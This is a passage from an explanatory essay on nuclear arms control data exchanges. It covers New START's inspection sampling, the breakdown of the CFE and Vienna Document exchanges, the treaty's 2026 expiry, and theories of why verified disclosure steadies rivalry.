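A quicker estimate assumes that every check has the same nine-in-ten chance of missing, which gives 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. The next table shows the result for other amounts of cheating, and over three years if the violations remain in place and inspectors draw a new sample each year.

| Missiles with undeclared warheads, out of 400 | Chance of discovery in one year | Chance of discovery in three years |
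|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 26% |
| 20 | 40% | 79% |
| 40 | 66% | 96% |
| 80 | 90% | More than 99% |

The inspectors would probably miss four missiles carrying two extra warheads each, but eight more warheads in a force of 1,550 would hardly matter in a war. Forty such missiles would add 80 warheads, or about 5 per cent, but the country would have only a 4 per cent chance of hiding them for three years.

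Several assumptions make these odds look better than they were in practice. Some Type One visits went to bomber bases, and if two of the ten did, the one-year chance for 40 missiles falls to 57 per cent. Inspectors could not examine missiles on submarines at sea, so a cheating state would put the extra warheads there if it could keep those submarines away from port during inspections. The calculation also assumes that nobody can remove a warhead after the team chooses a silo and before it gets there, and that inspectors can always tell how many objects are under the covers.

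The assumption that the choice is random matters less than it seems to. Inspectors chose a base first and then a missile, so a country might consider keeping all its violations at one base. This would work only if it could predict which base the inspectors would skip. If it had ten equal bases and the inspectors visited each of them once, putting all 40 violations at a single base would guarantee discovery, while spreading them evenly would bring the chance back to 65 per cent.

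Sampling deters cheating because a country risks much more than it stands to gain. A country that cheats successfully gets a few dozen extra warheads that it cannot mention in public. If it is caught, its rival has physical evidence of a false declaration, and may leave the treaty and build up its own force. Edward Warner, the defense secretary's representative at the negotiations, argued along these lines to senators in July 2010. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start* quotes him as saying that each side knew the other would have "a significant capability to uncover discrepancies". Warner was defending a treaty he had helped to negotiate, but the arithmetic supports his argument, at least for large-scale cheating. Both countries could also legally keep spare warheads in storage, so secretly loading them gained little except time.

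### What the public could see

Most of the data exchanged under New START stayed secret. Neither government could publish the coordinates, identifiers or site diagrams it received unless both agreed. Each could publish figures on its own forces, and either could release the three totals the treaty limited. START I had been more open. Each side could normally publish the contents of the other's notifications unless the other objected, but could never publish coordinates or inspectors' passport numbers.

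The first totals came out in 2011, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting* reported. The table compares them with the Arms Control Association's figures for February 2018, when the limits took effect.

| | US, 2011 | US, 2018 | Russia, 2011 | Russia, 2018 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads | 1,800 | 1,350 | 1,537 | 1,444 | 1,550 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 882 | 652 | 521 | 527 | 700 |
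| All launchers and bombers | 1,124 | 800 | 865 | 779 | 800 |

Russia was already below two of the limits when the treaty began, and could have added 179 deployed missiles and bombers without breaking the treaty. Its warhead total rose for a time, reaching 1,796 in September 2016 before it fell below the limit. Some American commentators took the rise as a sign that Russia would not comply. The public totals could not show whether Russia was building up its forces or loading new missiles before it retired the old ones. American officials had the list of individual missiles, so they were much better placed to tell.

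### How the exchange ran

The U.S. State Department counted 43 types of notification. By February 2018 the two countries had exchanged more than 14,700 notifications, or about 2,100 a year. By early 2023 the total was above 25,000, so the average had hardly changed, even though relations had been poor since Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

Inspections were just as regular. Each country used all 18 of its inspections in the first year, according to U.S. State Department slides, and the Arms Control Association's figure of 252 by February 2018 equals 36 a year for seven years. The total had passed 300 when the COVID-19 pandemic stopped the visits in March 2020. They never resumed, and Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, three years before it expired. The messages and six-monthly updates continued throughout the pandemic, but no inspectors checked them on the ground between March 2020 and the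 suspension.

People who worked with the data valued its continuity most. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, described the database as a living document because notifications kept it current between full exchanges. General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American nuclear forces, told senators in 2010 that without the treaty the United States would soon lose insight into Russian forces and have to plan for the worst case. Both wanted the Senate to approve the treaty. American satellites would have kept counting Russian silos without it, so the officials' argument is strongest for warheads, which no satellite could count, and for mobile missiles.

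The commission was less successful with disputes that went beyond missing information. To get down to 800 launchers, the United States converted some of the missile tubes on its submarines and some B-52 bombers so that they could no longer carry nuclear weapons. The treaty allowed this and provided for showing a converted tube next to an unconverted one. In February 2018, Russia complained that it could not confirm that the changes were permanent. If Russia was right, the true American total was above 800. The two governments agreed on which tubes and aircraft were involved but disagreed on whether the work met the treaty's standard, and the commission did not settle the dispute.

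### Shorter-range weapons, stored warheads and China

American critics of New START complained at least as much about what it left out. The treaty did not cover shorter-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia had roughly 2,000 and the United States a few hundred. It could therefore leave out a Russian missile aimed at Warsaw while covering one aimed at Chicago. The Obama administration agreed that this was a gap and said the next round of talks should cover these weapons. The Senate asked the president to seek such talks within a year, but Russia wanted the United States to remove its nuclear bombs from Europe first, and the talks never began.

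The treaty also did not cover warheads in storage. In 2018 the United States had 1,350 warheads on 652 missiles and bombers, which was only part of their capacity, since a single Trident II can carry eight. It could have added hundreds more in a crisis, and Russia could have done the same on a smaller scale. Supporters replied that the limit of 800 launchers at least restricted where extra warheads could go, and that counting stored warheads would be much harder. A warhead is small enough to move in a van, and inspectors would have to enter storage bunkers and confirm that a sealed container held a real one without learning how it worked. No treaty had required this. The supporters were right about what was possible in 2010, but leaving out stored warheads meant that the exchanged figures described each country's forces on a normal day, not what it could have had ready a few months later.

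Later, the main complaint about New START was that it left out China. In 2020 the Trump administration wanted any successor to include China, whose stockpile the Pentagon estimated at the time to be in the low 200s of warheads. A Chinese official, Fu Cong, replied that China would gladly join if the United States came down to its level. A common ceiling made little sense when China's arsenal was that small, because China could have multiplied its deployed force several times and still complied. The critics' case became stronger as the arsenal grew, because the United States had to consider two large rivals while a treaty with only one of them limited its own forces. By 2024 the Pentagon's estimate was above 600 warheads.

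That is a good argument for a higher American ceiling or for an agreement with Beijing, but a weaker one against exchanging data with Moscow. Giving up the exchange would have reduced what the United States knew about Russian missiles without adding to what it knew about Chinese ones.

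## How the exchanges broke down, 2007 to 2026

New START outlasted the other exchanges. The CFE Treaty was the first to fail, after a dispute that had little to do with its data. In 1999 the parties signed an updated version that gave each country its own ceiling, since the Warsaw Pact no longer existed. Russia ratified it, but NATO's members refused to until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised at the signing. The original 1990 treaty therefore stayed in force, with flank limits that Russia still found too tight.

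### Russia and the CFE Treaty

On 12 December 2007, three days before the annual exchange was due, Russia stopped carrying out the treaty. According to commonspace.eu, a news site that covers the Caucasus, its reasons were NATO's eastward expansion, American plans for missile defences in Europe, and the allies' refusal to ratify the updated treaty. The complaint about ratification was partly justified. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had joined NATO in 2004 without being parties to the old treaty, so it didn't limit the forces NATO could station there, and only the updated treaty would have let them join. But Russia could have removed the obstacle to ratification by bringing its troops home.

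The treaty allowed a state to withdraw at 150 days' notice but had no rule for suspending it. NATO's members kept sending Russia their data each December through 2010, four times in all, without receiving Russia's in return. In November 2011 the United States stopped sending Russia its data, and its allies followed. They kept exchanging data with the other parties, and the United States said it would still tell Russia about any significant change in American forces in Europe.

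Commonspace.eu reports that by then Russia had increased its deployments in the North and South Caucasus. Its neighbours still received a list of Russian units each year under the Vienna Document, but there were far fewer inspections to check it. The list also left out the Russian forces in Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two regions of Georgia that Russia had occupied since the August 2008 war.

Russia formally left the CFE Treaty on 7 November 2023, blaming NATO's enlargement, most recently to Finland. Other states lost no information, because Russia had been outside the data exchange for almost sixteen years. NATO's members condemned the withdrawal the same day, and those that were parties to the treaty said they would suspend it because they would not stay bound by limits that no longer applied to Russia. The suspensions had more practical effect than Russia's withdrawal, since any state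 that suspended the treaty no longer had to declare its forces under it to anyone.

### Zapad and the meaning of one exercise

The Vienna Document lasted longer, but other states increasingly doubted what Russia told them under it. Their main example was Zapad ("West"), a large exercise that Russia and Belarus usually hold every four years. For Zapad 2017, the two governments announced 12,700 troops, 300 below the threshold that required them to invite observers from every OSCE state. Ursula von der Leyen, then Germany's defence minister, expected more than 100,000.

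*How Russia's retreat from the Vienna Document information exchange undermines European security* (Rosa-Hernández, 2023) describes the complaint by NATO's members that Russia arrived at such a low figure by splitting its large exercises into smaller ones, some regular and some called at short notice, and keeping each below 13,000 troops. Russia defended the short-notice exercises as readiness tests, which the Vienna Document exempts from advance notice. Under the document, a state also has to report only troops who train under a single operational command.

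For Zapad 2021, the Russian defence ministry itself announced up to 200,000 troops, while Belarus announced 12,800 on its own territory. The argument was now less about how many troops there were than about how many exercises they were taking part in. Planners would have to divide 200,000 troops into at least sixteen exercises to keep each one below the threshold for observers, though they could leave any troops at sea or east of the Urals out of the count.

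### Unanswered requests, 2021 and 2022

In 2014, Ukraine used the Vienna Document to invite unarmed foreign officers to see its own forces, but the authorities occupying Crimea kept them out. When Russia massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021, and again the following winter, Ukraine used the document's procedure for unusual military activity both times.

In 2021 Russia refused to explain the build-up and said it had no obligation to. But it let a Swiss team inspect the Voronezh and Belgorod regions, close to the Ukrainian border, and later withdrew some of the troops.

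In January 2022 Russia and Belarus announced a joint exercise called Allied Resolve. Latvia asked to send inspectors to Russia to check whether Russia should have given formal notice of its activities. Russia refused, citing COVID-19, and soon stopped accepting any inspections or evaluation visits. The Latvian defence ministry said the epidemic had not prevented Russia from moving large numbers of troops. On 11 February Ukraine again asked for an explanation. Russia did not reply within the 48 hours allowed and did not attend the meeting Ukraine then called. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February.

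The procedures did not prevent the war, and Rosa-Hernández says the document's designers never gave it the means to do so. In her view, it helped Ukraine and NATO members draw public attention to the build-up and put their suspicions on record.

Whether Russia's refusals also served as a warning depends on how often it refused when it was not about to attack. Suppose that in January 2022 a government put the chance of an invasion at 40 per cent. It might assume that Russia would refuse inspectors 95 per cent of the time if it was planning an attack, and 60 per cent of the time if it only wanted to frighten Ukraine. After a refusal, the government should put the chance of an invasion at:

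(0.40 × 0.95) ÷ (0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.60) ≈ 0.51

These figures are invented, but they show why the refusal was only a modest warning. Russia had given unhelpful answers about its exercises for years, so its neighbours learned little from one more. If Russia had usually cooperated, refusing only 10 per cent of the time when it had no plan to attack, the same refusal would have raised the estimate to 86 per cent.

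Russia's silence in February 2022 was hard to interpret because it had also been silent in 2021, when no invasion followed. Its treatment of inspectors was a better sign, since it had admitted the Swiss during the first build-up but turned the Latvians away during the second, when the pandemic was no longer new. Governments also had stronger evidence from satellite photographs and intelligence that the United States had been sharing since late 2021, yet some still doubted that Russia would invade.

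### The annual figures stop

Russia ended its part in the Vienna Document's data exchange in January 2023. On 16 January Konstantin Gavrilov, the head of its arms control delegation in Vienna, wrote to the chairman of the OSCE's security forum that Russia would not supply its figures for 2023. Rosa Hernández's *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange* (2023) quotes the letter but dates it to January 2022. This must be a slip, because the letter discusses other countries' conduct in the 2023 exchange, and European Pravda's *Russia refuses to disclose information about its armed forces to OSCE* (2023) gives the later date.

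Gavrilov gave two main reasons: the Czech Republic had stopped meeting its commitments to Russia, and Ukraine had said it would not take part in the 2023 exchange or send certain routine notifications. Russia assumed that any figures it gave to other states would reach these two. Gavrilov also accused 29 states of sending some notifications late and the Netherlands of taking Russia off its list of recipients. His complaint that Bulgaria, Poland and France had not invited Russian officers to their bases also appears in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kremlin refuses to disclose military data to OSCE members*. The US State Department replied that the United States was sending the required information to every OSCE state, including Russia.

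Some of these complaints were probably accurate, but they described how other states had reacted after Russia invaded Ukraine, a fellow member. A country at war has an obvious reason not to give its attacker a list of its units and their locations, but Ukraine still supplied its figures. An official from one OSCE state told Rosa Hernández that by February 2023 fifty states had reported and four more, including Ukraine, had done so late. Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan had sent nothing for years, which left Russia as the only other member that had not reported.

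Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, had objected more generally in August 2022 that without trust, verification becomes a source of intelligence. Verification had always been a source of intelligence, and in 1990 governments had thought the exchange worthwhile because they all gained intelligence from it. In 2023 Russia could still collect other countries' figures without giving its own, as it had done under the CFE Treaty between 2007 and 2011.

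In March 2023 Gavrilov complained that Russia had learned from the press about Orion-23, a large multinational exercise in France. His delegation also said that Russia was not renouncing the Vienna Document and that its next steps would depend on other states. Belarus, Russia's ally, had announced in mid-2022 that it would resume verification, and Rosa-Hernández thinks Belarus could pass the data it received to Russia even if Russia left the Vienna Document.

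### New START from the pandemic to the suspension

New START nearly expired in February 2021, before Russia suspended it. The Trump administration had offered a short extension if Russia agreed to freeze its warheads and accept new verification measures, but Russia refused. On 3 February, two days before the treaty was due to expire, Presidents Biden and Putin agreed to the single five-year extension it allowed.

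The two countries had paused inspections by mutual agreement in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors from its bases, citing obstacles to sending its own inspectors to the United States. Washington denied that such obstacles existed, according to the Arms Control Association (2023). The treaty's commission was to discuss the matter in Cairo that November, but Russia called off the meeting. It first described this as a postponement, then refused to set a new date, blaming American rhetoric and actions over the war in Ukraine (Arms Control Association).

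On 31 January 2023 the US State Department found Russia in violation of New START for refusing inspections and talks. *Russia Rejects U.S. Claim of New START Violations* (The Moscow Times, 2023) noted that the department did not accuse Russia of having too many warheads. Anatoly Antonov, the Russian ambassador in Washington, blamed the United States and said that Russia remained committed to the treaty.

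Three weeks later, on 21 February, Putin announced that Russia would suspend its participation. He cited British and French nuclear weapons, which the treaty did not cover, and Western efforts to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia in Ukraine (Congressional Research Service, *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*, 2026). He said Russia would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and brought Britain and France into arms control talks (Liang and Kimball, *New START on the Brink*, 2026). Russia also promised to keep to the treaty's limits on weapons. The war explains the timing better than British and French forces do, since those forces were already outside the treaty when Russia signed and later extended it.

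Russia delivered formal notice on 28 February and stopped sending data and treaty notifications the same day. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and therefore considered every missing message a new violation. It responded much faster than it had over the CFE Treaty, withholding its own six-monthly update in March and its notifications from 1 June. The State Department called withholding the update a "lawful countermeasure", according to Defense Daily. The department still published the three American totals, so Russia could see how many warheads the United States said it had deployed, but not which missiles or bases they belonged to.

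### Counting warheads without declarations

The suspension made the warhead limit especially hard to check because Russia was so close to it. Russia's last declaration, for 1 September 2022, listed 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the maximum. Had it listed 1,200, American analysts could have been wrong by a few hundred and still been sure that Russia was complying.

The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes the information analysts had lost. Twice a year, Russia had declared its total number of warheads and the number at each base. Analysts could update these figures from Russia's notifications and check them through inspections. Satellites could not supply all of this information.

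Suppose Russia sends one submarine with 16 missiles for a long refit and brings another with 16 missiles into service. Satellites can watch both submarines, and the number of missiles stays the same. If each missile on the old submarine carried four warheads and each on the new one carries six, Russia's total has risen by 32 warheads, from 1,549 to 1,581. When the treaty was working, the next update would have shown this. Without these updates, analysts have to guess how the new submarine is loaded, and every later change adds another guess.

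The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, Russian and German arms control experts, thought that satellites could probably still check the limits of 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 800 launchers and bombers. It expected the warhead limit to be harder. The American findings fit that prediction:

| Year | US assessment of Russia's deployed warheads |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Probably below the limit at the end of the year; any excess earlier was not militarily significant |
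| 2023 | No large-scale activity above the limits |
| 2024 | Probably close to the limit for much of the year; may have exceeded it by a small number at times |
| 2025 | Probably close to the limit for much of the year; likely exceeded it towards the end |

For both 2024 and 2025, the State Department had high confidence that there was no large breach, and it concluded that Russia's non-compliance did not threaten American national security. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported the first finding, and the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (2026) reported the last.

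These findings are good evidence that Russia did not use the suspension to build up quickly, but weaker evidence of a small breach. The earlier finding was only that Russia "may have exceeded" the limit. Its force was one warhead below the limit when the data stopped, and an estimate that was off by 2 per cent would be off by about 30 warheads. The later finding is firmer, though the State Department still could not check it on the ground. Russia could have answered the question, but in December 2024 it repeated that it would respect the limits and declined to discuss the American concerns. The department conceded that inspections and data would not have removed every doubt.

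Estimates from outside government can't settle the matter either. According to the same Congressional Research Service paper, the Federation of American Scientists puts Russia's deployed warheads at about 1,718 and America's at about 1,770. Both numbers are above the treaty's limit of 1,550, but they don't show that either country broke it, because the Federation counts weapons stored at bomber bases, while the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead.

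New weapons will make the estimates harder. *Russia Tests New Heavy Missile* (Liang, 2026) reports that Russia successfully tested the Sarmat, a large land-based missile, on 12 May 2026 and planned to put the first regiment on duty by the end of the year. The Sarmat can probably carry up to ten warheads. The missile it replaces could carry as many, so replacing it need not add warheads. But without New START's notifications and inspections, American analysts will find it harder to tell how many each new missile carries.

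### The treaty expires

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The offer did not include inspections or data exchanges. President Trump told a reporter that it sounded like a good idea, but on 4 February 2026, the day before the treaty expired, the Russian foreign ministry said it still had no formal reply.

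Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, describes reported last-minute talks in Abu Dhabi, in which American and Russian representatives discussed keeping the limits informally for six months while they negotiated. The Kremlin's spokesman confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not. On 5 February Trump wrote that instead of extending New START, the United States should seek a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". RFE/RL reported that when Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, was asked later that month whether the two sides had a quiet understanding to respect the old limits, he said, "I know of no such agreement."

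The United States in effect rejected the offer by letting it lapse and making clear that it wanted something else. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, explained why in Geneva on 6 February, repeating older American complaints that New START left out Russia's shorter-range weapons and China. Republicans in Congress had also lost patience with Russia. In a letter to the secretary of state, Mast (2026), the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that Russia had blatantly violated the treaty while its terms constrained the United States. Mark Schneider (2026), a former Pentagon official, supported Trump's decision in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, an essay for a think tank that favours a stronger American nuclear force.

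Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated New START, favoured accepting the offer. She told senators on 3 February that if the United States started adding warheads to its missiles, Russia might be able to add them faster. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces at a United Nations research institute, doubts that Russia wants to. He told Michigan Public (2026) that the war had left Russia short of money and that it cared about its arsenal mainly as proof that it is America's equal. The two views are compatible, since Russia may be able to add warheads quickly and still prefer not to pay for them.

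Putin's offer would have been hard to check, as its critics said. Washington already doubted that Russia was keeping to 1,550 warheads, and another year without data would not have eased that doubt. But accepting the offer would have done the United States little harm, because it could have kept planning for a larger force in the meantime. It would also have gained a public Russian promise and some time for talks.

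On 11 February Russia made much the same promise alone, when its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that it would respect the limits as long as the United States did not exceed them. This gives each side a reason for restraint, but neither now has to tell the other how many warheads it has deployed. If either government overestimates the other's force, it could conclude that the other has already exceeded the limits.

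### How far each arsenal could grow

The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates how many stored warheads each country could add to its deployed force. The figures below do not mean that either country has added these warheads or decided to.

| Force | United States could add | Russia could add | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 | About 400 | Slow; refilling 50 empty American silos would take several years |
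| Submarine missiles | 400–500 realistically, 800–900 at most | 200–300 | Many months for the American fleet |
| Bombers | Up to 800 | Hundreds | Days or weeks |

At most, each deployed arsenal could nearly double, but the Federation considers this highly unlikely. A submarine that carried eight warheads on every missile would have less choice of targets, because it could not fire a missile with only one or two. Submarines would also have to return to port in turn to load the extra warheads. Weapons loaded on bombers would be more exposed to accidents and terrorist attacks than weapons in storage.

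The United States could also reopen the four missile tubes it had disabled on each submarine to comply with New START. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million for this work, to begin after the treaty expired. Russia had complained in 2018 that it could not confirm that such changes were permanent. The American plan shows that Russia was right to think the changes were reversible, though it doesn't prove that the tubes broke the treaty's rules at the time.

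DiNanno said in Geneva that the United States could draw on its stored weapons if the president ordered it. American planners now have to consider that Russia could do the same with the weapons in its column of the table. They might not notice additional Russian warheads for some time. The Federation therefore expects planners in both countries to rely more on worst-case assumptions, as McNamara did in the 1960s.

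### Launch notices and the Shenzhen statement

One exchange of nuclear information survived. The 1988 agreement on ballistic missile launches was separate from New START, and Russia did not suspend it. The two countries still tell each other before they test an intercontinental or submarine-launched missile.

In August 2026 the United States and 40 other countries called on governments to give at least 24 hours' notice of launches of long-range missiles and space rockets. The Russian foreign ministry dismissed the appeal as legally unfounded and said it was meant for states without a notification arrangement. According to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026), the ministry said that Russia already sends such notices to the United States on a reciprocal basis. This is the most recent confirmation that the notices continue. RT is state media,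 but the claim is consistent with a test in October, when the United States sent aircraft to observe a Bulava missile launch before a Russian submarine fired it in the Sea of Okhotsk. The aircraft alone do not prove that a notice arrived, because Russia had also published airspace warnings.

Launch notices are easier to keep up than the rest of the exchange was, because they reveal little about the size of a country's forces and the sender also benefits from avoiding a false alarm. They can't replace the database because they cover only missiles that are about to be fired, not the hundreds that remain in their silos.

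Talks on anything broader had not begun by December 2026. In October Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister for arms control, saw no basis for a dialogue with the United States, according to RIA Novosti's *Рябков* (2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the first three-way meeting of its kind. Their joint statement repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

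Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that the statement set out no steps to limit arsenals or manage the risks. It also did not restore any exchange of data. However, Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts. This may be a sign of movement, since a Chinese ambassador said in February that China would not join disarmament talks at this stage. But Trump said that morning that the Chinese had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons if China stopped building, which suggests that China had not dropped the idea of US cuts.

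Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, was less hopeful. His Arms Control Today editorial, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), notes that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France have had a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. Kimball wants all five to freeze the size of their nuclear forces while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START.

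The day after the summit, Ryabkov said there were no grounds for claiming that a formal dialogue on nuclear arms control was about to begin, either with the United States alone or among the three. He acknowledged that the leaders' meeting might bring a detailed discussion closer. But he also thought it would be rash to treat security as only a matter of nuclear weapons when new kinds of arms were appearing, as Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026) reported.

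## Why regular disclosure is credited with steadying competition

When New START expired, arms control specialists warned that the nuclear rivalry could become more dangerous even before either side added a warhead. *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, says that losing the exchanged data and the treaty's commission could lead to worst-case planning and misunderstanding. That warning assumes that the exchanges had steadied the competition. Theorists have offered several reasons why they might have, some much better supported than others.

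### Worst-case planning

In 1961 the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin published *Strategy and Arms Control*, which became the standard work on the subject. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019), they argued that enemies share some interests, such as avoiding a war neither wants and spending less on the arms competition. They thought rivals could cooperate to prevent false alarms and to assure each other that both would show restraint. In *Promoting Peace with Information* (2006), the political scientist Dan Lindley lists their book among the sources of the view, which became common among arms controllers, that mistaken worst-case estimates cause or worsen arms races.

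Take a country that has 900 missiles. Its rival knows only that the number lies between 500 and 1,500, with every figure equally likely. If the rival's planners prepared for the middle of the range, they would run an even chance of facing more missiles than they had planned for. If they will accept only a one-in-ten chance, they have to plan for the 90th percentile:

500 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 1,400

Five hundred of those missiles do not exist. If the country then declares its force, and the rival can narrow the range to between 850 and 950, the same rule gives:

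850 + 0.9 × 100 = 940

The overestimates add up when both countries plan this way. In the next table, each starts with 900 missiles and builds until it matches the number it plans for. Their estimates stay as uncertain as before, so each country's planning figure is always 500 above the other's actual total without declarations and 40 above it with them.

| | Each side's missiles without declarations | Each side's missiles with declarations |
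|---|---|---|
| Start | 900 | 900 |
| After one round | 1,400 | 940 |
| After two rounds | 1,900 | 980 |
| After three rounds | 2,400 | 1,020 |

Neither country wants to get ahead, yet without declarations both more than double their forces. Declarations slow the build-up but do not stop it, because each side still adds a small margin. An agreed ceiling would stop it. The build-up also depends on each country wanting to match the other. A country might feel safe with half as many missiles as its rival, perhaps because it keeps its own on submarines that are hard to find. It would then need only 700 against an estimated 1,400 and have no reason to build more.

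Planners may also doubt the declaration. If they think it might be worthless, they have to allow for the original range as well:

| Planners' confidence in the declaration | Missiles they plan for |
|---|---|
| None | 1,400 |
| 50% | 1,300 |
| 80% | 1,000 |
| 90% | 945 |
| Complete | 940 |

At 50 per cent confidence, the planners get less than a quarter of the benefit. They accept a one-in-ten risk overall, but all of that risk falls in the half of cases where the declaration is worthless, so in those cases they can accept a one-in-five risk and plan for 1,300 missiles. Most of the improvement comes as confidence rises from 50 to 80 per cent, which is a good argument for paying for inspectors. A declaration can also make matters worse. If the planners were sure that the country was lying and had more than 950 missiles, they would plan for 1,445, which is more than if it had declared nothing.

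The missile gap and McNamara's account of it show that American planners reasoned this way. There is less evidence that declarations changed their plans. American intelligence sharply cut its estimate of the missing Soviet weapons within about two months of the first CFE exchange, but Western armies were already shrinking, so it is hard to say whether the correction led to any cuts.

Lindley thinks arms control did more by making the future predictable. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed each superpower two sites with up to 100 defensive missiles apiece, so both could work out what defences their own missiles would face years later. SALT II went further with a pessimistic counting rule. Once a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, the treaty counted every deployed missile of that type as carrying them. This could overstate the number of warheads, but it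 gave both sides the same figure to plan with. In both cases, though, the predictability came more from the agreed limits and rules than from exchanged data.

The end of New START's data exchange in 2023 offers a partial test of the worst-case argument. Later that year, a bipartisan American commission recommended a range of options for expanding the country's nuclear arsenal. In June 2024 Pranay Vaddi, the White House official responsible for arms control, said that the United States might need to deploy more weapons if its adversaries' arsenals kept developing as they were. Yet the Federation of American Scientists notes that President Biden's 2024 nuclear weapons guidance did not order an increase. So more than a year without Russian data did not by itself lead Washington to add warheads. This is only weak evidence against the argument, because Russia had promised to stay within the treaty's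 limits and satellites could still detect a large build-up.

### Bargaining when states hide their strength

War harms both sides, so two governments that agreed on how a war would end could both do better by settling on similar terms without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asks why they sometimes fail to do so. He gives the example of two states dividing $100, where a war would cost each of them $20. If each is certain that it would win, each expects $80 from war and will accept nothing less, so no division can satisfy both. If they agree that the odds are even, each expects only $30 from war, and both would prefer any division that gives each of them more than $30. With these costs, a deal is impossible only when the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 140 per cent.

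Fearon argues that governments have reasons to mislead each other, which can keep them from sharing the information that should lead two rational governments to the same estimate and let them find a deal. A state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions or deter a challenge, as Khrushchev did with his missiles. It may also conceal its strength, because an enemy that knew its capabilities or plans could counter them. A weak state would make the same boasts as a strong one, so its rival can't judge its strength from words alone.

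This problem led German leaders to give little weight to a true warning in July 1914. Their foreign secretary had written to his ambassador in London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador in St. Petersburg that Russia could not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia.

The Russo-Japanese War of 1904 is closer to the problem that data exchanges address. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, and they refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria because they did not think Japan would dare to attack. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how far a decade of reform had improved its own largely untested army. Fearon points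 out that Japan had no good way to correct the Russians' mistake. Russian leaders would not have believed a claim about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

Inspectors can solve part of this problem, because a rival has to take a tank regiment more seriously once the rival's own officers have counted the tanks. But a list of Japanese regiments would probably not have prevented the war of 1904, because Russian leaders seem to have underestimated Japanese fighting ability more than Japanese numbers. Inspectors also cannot measure how much a government is willing to suffer for its aims. Fearon shows that uncertainty about this can cause war even when both sides agree on who is stronger.

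He also describes wars that better information could not prevent. Two gunslingers may both prefer peace to a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and neither can prove that he won't. States are in the same position when striking first gives a large advantage. In the $100 example, suppose the first state has a 75 per cent chance of winning if it attacks and a 30 per cent chance if it waits to be attacked. It needs at least $55 to stay at peace. The second state, which has a 70 per cent chance of winning if it attacks first, needs at least $50. Together they need $105, but there is only $100 to divide, so no peaceful deal would hold even if each state knew everything about the other's forces.

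Measures that make surprise attacks harder can help with this, including honest notice of large exercises. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, a reprinted essay from 1960, similarly thought that each superpower could benefit from giving up some of its own ability to launch a surprise attack if the other lost that ability too.

*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that the conditions he describes are necessary for war but not sufficient. On this view, when one crisis ends in war and a similar one does not, the difference is due to chance. If that is right, verified figures may well lower the odds of war, but nobody will be able to identify a particular war that they prevented.

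### Showing peaceful intentions

A government can learn from accurate figures what its rival has, but not what the rival wants. Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) argues that to convince others of its motives, a peaceful state has to do something that an aggressive state would lose too much by imitating.

Publishing force totals does not show that a state is peaceful, because an aggressive state can publish them too, whether true or false. Admitting inspectors at short notice is stronger evidence, because a peaceful state loses some privacy, while a state secretly preparing an attack must either stop its preparations or risk exposure. But an aggressive state whose declared forces are already large enough for its aims loses little by letting inspectors count them.

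The Soviet Union's behaviour in the late 1980s fits this argument well. It destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States under the INF Treaty and announced a cut of 500,000 troops. A government planning to invade western Europe would hardly have done either. By comparison, the Warsaw Pact gave up little by publishing its totals in January 1989, and NATO disputed them. Disclosure probably reassured Western governments mainly by letting them confirm that the missile and troop cuts were real.

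An offer to share information can increase suspicion when the side making it gives up little. In July 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which American and Soviet aircraft would photograph each other's territory. According to Lindley, he hoped to calm tensions, but Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, expected the United States to gain more intelligence than it gave away, because the Soviet Union was much harder to observe. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal as a Western espionage plot. Eisenhower may have been sincere, but the offer couldn't show this, because a president who wanted only to spy could have made it too.

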